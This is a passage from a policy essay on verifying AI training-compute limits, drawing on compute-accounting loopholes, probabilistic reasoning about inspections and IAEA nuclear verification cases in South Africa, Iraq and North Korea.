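| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that common estimates of gains in training efficiency are misleading, but recent data suggests that the pace of these gains may have increased. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's published figures for pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before any further training. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Some of this may come from larger runs, but if better methods explain much of it, the sixfold figure could already be too low.

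A gain of this size affects almost every check a verifier makes. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilization needs about 32,500 H100s, which draw about 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Two years later, with sixfold gains each year, the same result would need about 900 chips and 1.3 megawatts. Satellites can reliably detect the first cluster but not the second. In a declared fleet of 100,000 chips, the run's share would shrink from 33% to 0.9%, well below the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve.

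Commenters on LessWrong disagree about how serious this is. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If those abilities appear only in the largest runs, a rule aimed at large runs still covers them. But the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so that protection would be temporary.

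### Work that does not count

A declaration has to include only the runs that the rule covers, so a narrow rule makes completeness easier to achieve without giving the verifier any more information. Besides one long training run, developers fine-tune the model, abandon versions that turn out badly, generate synthetic data (training data produced by other models), and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

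California's SB 53 counts the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention the rest. The EU's guidelines are broader but leave out the training of a teacher, and probably also an abandoned run if nothing from it went into the final model. Casper and colleagues would count nearly everything. The table applies the three approaches to an invented project:

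| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data that is not public | 1 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned runs | 3 × 10^25 | Probably does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
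| Training the teacher | 8 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
| **Total** | **2 × 10^26** | **9 × 10^25** | **8 × 10^25** (listed items only) | **2 × 10^26** |

The project used twice as much compute as California's threshold, but the developer could reasonably conclude that the law did not cover the model, in which case the developer would not have been hiding anything.

New York's legislature tried to close part of this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

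The best-known example of a narrow count is the Chinese company DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. They also criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated computations and discarded versions.

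They propose seven principles for closing such loopholes:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spent on the project.
2. Leave out free, open models and data from other developers. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and treat the work so far as free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rule does not discourage it.
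4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute. Human-written data is expensive but takes no computation, while machine-generated data is the opposite, so a developer could keep one figure low by raising the other.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for instance every three or six months.

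The first principle is the hardest to apply, because research for one model often helps with the next. If several models share the same experiments, the developer has to decide how much of the experiments' compute to count toward each model. Itemized reports would at least let an auditor see how the developer made that choice.

Unlogged further training of an existing model needs separate treatment, because a modest amount can change the model substantially without adding much to its total training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a second threshold for further training of models the bill already covered.

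### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response to more efficient training is a lower threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The Chinese technology site quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

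David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. In October, he said a draft bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he argued that 10^25 was about 100 times below the level of leading models (reported in EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for most of its own models. The concern about smaller companies is still reasonable, but a minimum revenue or computing budget could exempt them.

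A lower threshold is also harder to verify. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes up a tenth as much of a developer's capacity as one of 10^25, so the accounts would have to be ten times as precise. And if efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, regulators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering models of the same ability. A threshold of 10^26 would fall below 10^24 in less than three years.

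### Counting all research computing

A regulator could instead limit or monitor all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. A developer would then gain nothing by splitting a run into smaller jobs on the same machines, or by calling part of it an experiment, because every hour of compute would count toward the same total. Dean and Larsen's disclosures would work this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

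The drawback is much closer supervision of ordinary research. Auditors would have to determine the purpose of thousands of experiments and decide whether work on a better monitoring tool, for example, also makes models more capable. The total would still omit any off-book cluster, and progress could continue under a compute cap because better methods get more out of the same number of chips. McCandlish argues that rules should also take into account what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

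### Testing what models can do

A rule based on ability would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took, and would exempt a large but harmless one. It would also make arguments about teachers and abandoned runs less important. But a reliable test is hard to choose. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, so regulators would constantly need new ones. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect.

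Some measures are available before training ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until they have made enough progress in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but warns that this one ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could therefore become much more capable while staying below the limit.

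Most capability tests come after the expensive part of training, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent the run. They also require access to the model, so a verifier has to find a secretly trained model before anyone can test it.

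## How much remaining doubt is acceptable?

Whichever checks a verifier uses, some chance remains that it missed a secret training run. Supporters of the different approaches disagree about how large a chance is acceptable and who should decide.

### What a clean inspection is worth

An inspection that finds nothing should lower the verifier's suspicion, but the amount depends on how likely the inspection was to catch a violation. Let s be the probability, before the inspection, that the developer is hiding a run. Let d be the chance that the inspection would expose such a run. If inspectors never wrongly accuse an honest developer, the probability after a clean result is:

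s × (1 − d) / (s × (1 − d) + 1 − s)

Imagine 1,000 developers, 50 of whom are hiding a run, so that s is 5%. If inspections catch 80% of violations, they expose 40 of the cheats and miss 10. The 960 developers with clean results then include 10 cheats, or about 1%. If inspections catch only 30%, they miss 35 cheats among 985 clean results, or about 3.6%. The starting suspicion matters just as much:

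| Suspicion before | After a clean result, 30% detection | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 74% | 44% | 17% |

A regulator that trusts a company and a foreign government that distrusts it could therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same clean report.

The value of d is also hard to know, because it must be the detection rate for the hiding method a cheat would choose, which will probably be the one the regime is worst at catching. A weak inspection can do harm if people overrate it. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that Iran agreed the timing, sites and equipment of some visits with inspectors in advance, then presented "no findings" statements as proof of compliance. If such a visit had a 5% chance of exposing a violation,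 finding nothing would lower a suspicion of 5% only to 4.8%.

Repeating a weak inspection helps if each visit has an independent chance of detecting an undeclared run. If each visit has a 30% chance, five visits that find nothing would reduce a 5% probability that such a run took place to about 0.9%. But if the developer used an undeclared cluster for the run, five visits to its declared data centers are no more likely to detect it than one visit.

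### When several checks fail together

Combining different kinds of checks helps less when they fail for the same reason. If three checks each catch half of all violations and fail independently, together they miss 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and catch 87.5%. If all three fail for the same reason, and so miss the same violations, together they catch 50%, the same as one check alone.

Real checks probably overlap partly in what they miss. Suppose 30% of violations use a method that defeats all three checks, and each check independently catches about 71% of the rest. Each check still catches half of all violations, but together they catch only 68%. Adding more checks with the same flaw could never raise the total above 70%, so a single new check that works against the remaining 30% would help more than any number of them.

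Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which they call largely independent. Three are technical (security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence). How independent they are depends on the method of cheating. Network taps and power sensors at declared sites would both miss an undeclared cluster elsewhere, and whistleblower programs and interviews might both fail if only a few loyal people knew of it. Intelligence agencies could still find the building. A verifier should therefore count the layers that would work against each kind of undeclared run, because only two of the six might work against an undeclared cluster.

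The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long combined evidence in this way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools. The IAEA compares a state's reports with its own inspectors' measurements and with outside information, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. It has also had to judge whether whole countries had left anything out of their declarations, and it reached three very different results in the early 1990s.

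### South Africa's old records

South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory of nuclear material was complete. This was difficult because a pilot plant had been enriching uranium since the 1970s without international inspection. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, and inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the plant had made.

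The inspectors used a balance much like the one for chip-hours. The uranium-235 that entered the plant had to equal the amount in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers and the losses. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many South African records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors compared production figures with the plant's operating logs and with its electricity use since 1980. They also analyzed many uranium samples and visited every site they asked to see.

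The balance did not quite add up. The inspectors thought poor measurement might be the reason, because the plant's managers had put little value on depleted uranium and had no formal program for measuring it. The inspectors reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, in March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had completed six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The inspectors had visited the intended test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1992 and correctly found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s but abandoned the site without testing a weapon. The inspectors' finding about the inventory was also correct. South Africa had melted down the weapons and returned the uranium to its civilian stock before the agreement took effect, so the declared material included it. The declaration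 covered all the material it had to, but it contained no information about the weapons.

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the inspectors then rechecked the balance, making four more visits and examining many thousands of operating records. This greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, and the agency now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output matched its input. A discrepancy at a second plant remained unresolved, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the weapons program. So even with a cooperative government and unusually good records, the agency could only judge that the remaining doubt was small.

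### Iraq's hidden buildings

Iraq carried out much of its secret nuclear program in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center that inspectors already visited, which makes the case the nuclear counterpart of a shadow run. An IAEA account attributes the failure to detect the program partly to inspectors' lack of authority to search such buildings. In 1997, the agency's members adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to give inspectors more information and wider access.

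Failures to detect violations do not always end in disaster. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts repeated failures to detect undeclared facilities under the older safeguards, but in each case the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Wars, intelligence and changes of policy contributed to these outcomes, as did inspections.

Even after years of intrusive inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA reported that it could not give absolute assurance that Iraq's account was complete, and that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgment. According to an agency report carried by ReliefWeb, the open questions included how far Iraq had progressed in weapons design and how much foreign help it had received.

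Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. According to the IAEA, by the following March they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, using air samplers and a vehicle that surveyed for radiation, and had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program since 1998. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search afterward found no revived program. A government that had started 80% sure of a violation would still have been 44% sure after an inspection with an 80% chance of detecting one found nothing. More inspections could have lowered that figure if the government had been willing to wait for them.

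### North Korea's samples

North Korea's declaration failed a test of the nuclear material. In May 1992, the country told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and changes at known rates afterward. If the plutonium and the waste had come from one batch, their isotopes would have been consistent with the same history.

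The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how North Korea's plutonium, its waste and the declared history of its fuel did not match one another. The waste indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, though a separate IAEA statement explains that inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

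To find out, the agency asked to examine two sites it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea had let inspectors see the visible part of a building at one of them, and later information pointed to a hidden lower level. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the agency was using information from another country. In March 1993, it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in violation of its safeguards agreement. The samples had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but no one had found what was missing.

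### What chip use leaves behind

Inspectors in South Africa and North Korea could test old claims because uranium and plutonium persist. An operator can hide or move the material, but whatever went into a plant still has to be somewhere, and the waste contains physical evidence of what happened. Computation leaves almost no such evidence on a chip, so an H100 that spent last March training a secret model looks much the same as one that sat idle.

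Some evidence lasts. Inspectors can count chips, and utilities keep meter readings, which resemble the electricity records from South Africa's plant. Storage systems may also keep counts of the data they have written. But these traces show roughly how busy the machines were, and apart from the utility's readings, the developer controls most of them. The most specific trace of a training run is the model, and its owner can copy it to another country and delete the original within hours.

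The memory snapshots in Shavit's scheme would create an artificial trace, but only from the day the verifier installed the system, so they could not reveal earlier training runs. A treaty on AI would probably have to accept that past training is largely unverifiable and aim for good records from its first day.

Counting chips is the closest match to nuclear practice. Krawec compares the IAEA's inventory lists to a confidential report of all the hardware in a data center. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, mainly because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Even a perfect chip inventory would prove less than a nuclear one, because chips can train a hidden model without leaving the data center, while building a hidden bomb requires taking uranium out of storage.

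### Three inspections or seven

Governments have had to put a number on acceptable doubt before. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Visiting the site could settle doubtful cases, but it also gave inspectors a chance to spy.

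Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. If the instruments had left 20 unexplained tremors a year, and one of them was a secret test, three random visits would have had a 15% chance of finding it and seven visits a 35% chance. A suspicion of 5% would have fallen to 4.3% after three clean visits or 3.3% after seven. (These figures are hypothetical, and inspectors who could pick the most suspicious tremors would have done better.)

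The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. Rejecting imperfect verification therefore left the tests that were hardest to verify without any limit.

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects arguments over how small an undeclared training run a treaty must be able to detect. Daley compares them to the disputes over a nuclear test ban, drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice or what other signs it would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

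A comparison of existing treaties supports the view that politics sets the standard. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions:

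| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear arsenals) | 58.7 |
| INF (US and Soviet missiles) | 53.7 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas agreements among many countries tended to be weaker. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for rather than how many violations it would catch. Still, the low score for biological weapons suggests that a technology can be dangerous enough to need strict verification and not get it.

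### More assurance, fewer secrets

Daley mainly argues that gains in one part of verification can cause losses in another. To judge whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a foreign inspector might want to know how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

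Better technology may not break this cycle. AI could help inspectors recognize a hidden run from small amounts of data, but it could also help them infer a laboratory's plans from the same data. A state has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records in ten years as well as today.

A more optimistic piece in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that can let one country run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. If they work at scale, they could greatly reduce how much of a declared run inspectors need to see. They help less with completeness because they cover only the work that a country declares. Daley adds that even a series of very limited reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

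*If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. Neither side had to show the other how it built its missiles. A network tap at the edge of a data center follows the same principle, but it is easier to evade because a model, unlike a missile, can leave on a disk that fits in a pocket.

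Daley proposes testing how much sensitive information each monitoring method reveals, and letting the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. Joint tests could also begin before negotiations. A group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete ban on nuclear tests. AI negotiators would not have that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that they can revise. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

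### Planning for the worst case

Someone who treats every possible way of cheating as if it were certain will never find an agreement verifiable. Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, warn people working on AI against this habit in their newsletter *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). They accept that governments cannot ignore worst cases when the stakes are high, but argue that good verification means not planning around them. In their experience, politics has been a greater obstacle to strong nuclear verification than technology.

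Others think AI is an exception. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives the opposite advice in its title. The strongest reason for assuming the worst is that one successful violation might be decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that sole control of superintelligence (AI better than people in nearly every domain) would probably bring geopolitical dominance. A country that missed one hidden run might have no chance to respond. Under most nuclear agreements, by contrast, a state that discovered a few extra missiles on the other side would still have its own missiles.

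But a state deciding whether to sign has to compare the agreement with the alternative, which is usually an open race. Let u be the chance that a rival hides a run and nobody notices, w the chance that such a run gives it a decisive lead, and v the chance that it would gain such a lead without any agreement. The agreement lowers the danger if:

u × w < v

Say a state thinks its rival has a 5% chance of cheating, and that inspectors would miss 70% of violations. Then u, the chance of an undetected violation, is 3.5%. If half of all missed runs led to dominance, the chance of the rival gaining dominance under the agreement would be 1.75%. A state that saw a 20% chance of losing an open race should prefer the agreement, however terrible defeat would be. A state that put its chance of losing at 1% should not sign just to avoid defeat, though it might still want an agreement to prevent an accident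 that would harm both countries.

The value of w could also be higher under an agreement than in a race, because the honest side has slowed down while the cheat has not. Daley therefore thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. The agreement he has in mind requires each side to declare large runs and have them monitored but lets both keep training, so an honest state would give up less by trusting the agreement.

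Faster detection reduces the danger even if the detection rate stays the same, because a rival state can respond before the developer has finished and copied the model. A verifier with a 60% chance of detecting a run within a week could be more useful to that state than one with a 90% chance of detecting it after a year.

### What each party could accept

Panda and McKeon distinguish checks within a state, such as the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear plants, from checks between states under an arms control treaty. For AI, companies that want assurance about their competitors are a third case. The three have different things to lose:

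| Who wants assurance | Loss from a missed run | Evidence it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic regulator | A dangerous model avoids the required safety measures | Company records, checked against suppliers' records and backed by legal powers |
| A rival company | Customers and months of progress | The findings of an auditor that all the companies trust |
| A rival state | Its security, perhaps permanently | Its own inspectors and intelligence, or equipment that both sides have examined |

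A domestic regulator can usually tolerate the most doubt about any one company. It can demand more documents, question staff and punish a violation it discovers years later, so it may only need to detect cheating often enough to make it not worth the risk. However, small doubts about many companies add up. If a regulator still thinks there is a 3.6% chance that each of ten developers is hiding a run, and the developers act independently, the chance that at least one is hiding a run is about 30%. At 1% each, it is about 10%. The regulator should care about this combined chance when a model could cause irreversible harm.

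A company that has agreed to slow down wants to know that its competitors have done the same. It cannot expect to see their job records, because sharing them would expose trade secrets and might break competition law, so it has to rely on an auditor's summary. It may tolerate fairly large errors in that summary if a competitor could gain only a few weeks by exploiting them. It can also resume its own work if it becomes suspicious. If the companies expect that whoever first reaches some level of AI capability will win the whole market, their position is closer to that of rival states.

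Rival states need the strongest evidence and have the least power to obtain it. A government cannot subpoena a company in its rival's territory, and it has little reason to trust the company's records, since the rival could have ordered the company to falsify them. It may learn of a hidden cluster from a spy or an intercepted message but be unable to show the evidence to anyone else. The accused state might also object to the use of information from another country, as North Korea did. The states would have to agree in advance what kind of suspicion entitles one of them to an inspection and what happens if the other refuses.

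In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher LaRoche and Panda argue for starting with domestic governance of AI, which they describe as harder and more urgent than international frameworks. A country with working chip inventories and audits would have more records to offer a foreign verifier, and it would know from experience how often its own checks failed. But the verifier would still have to test those records independently, because the government that collected them might be hiding an undeclared run.
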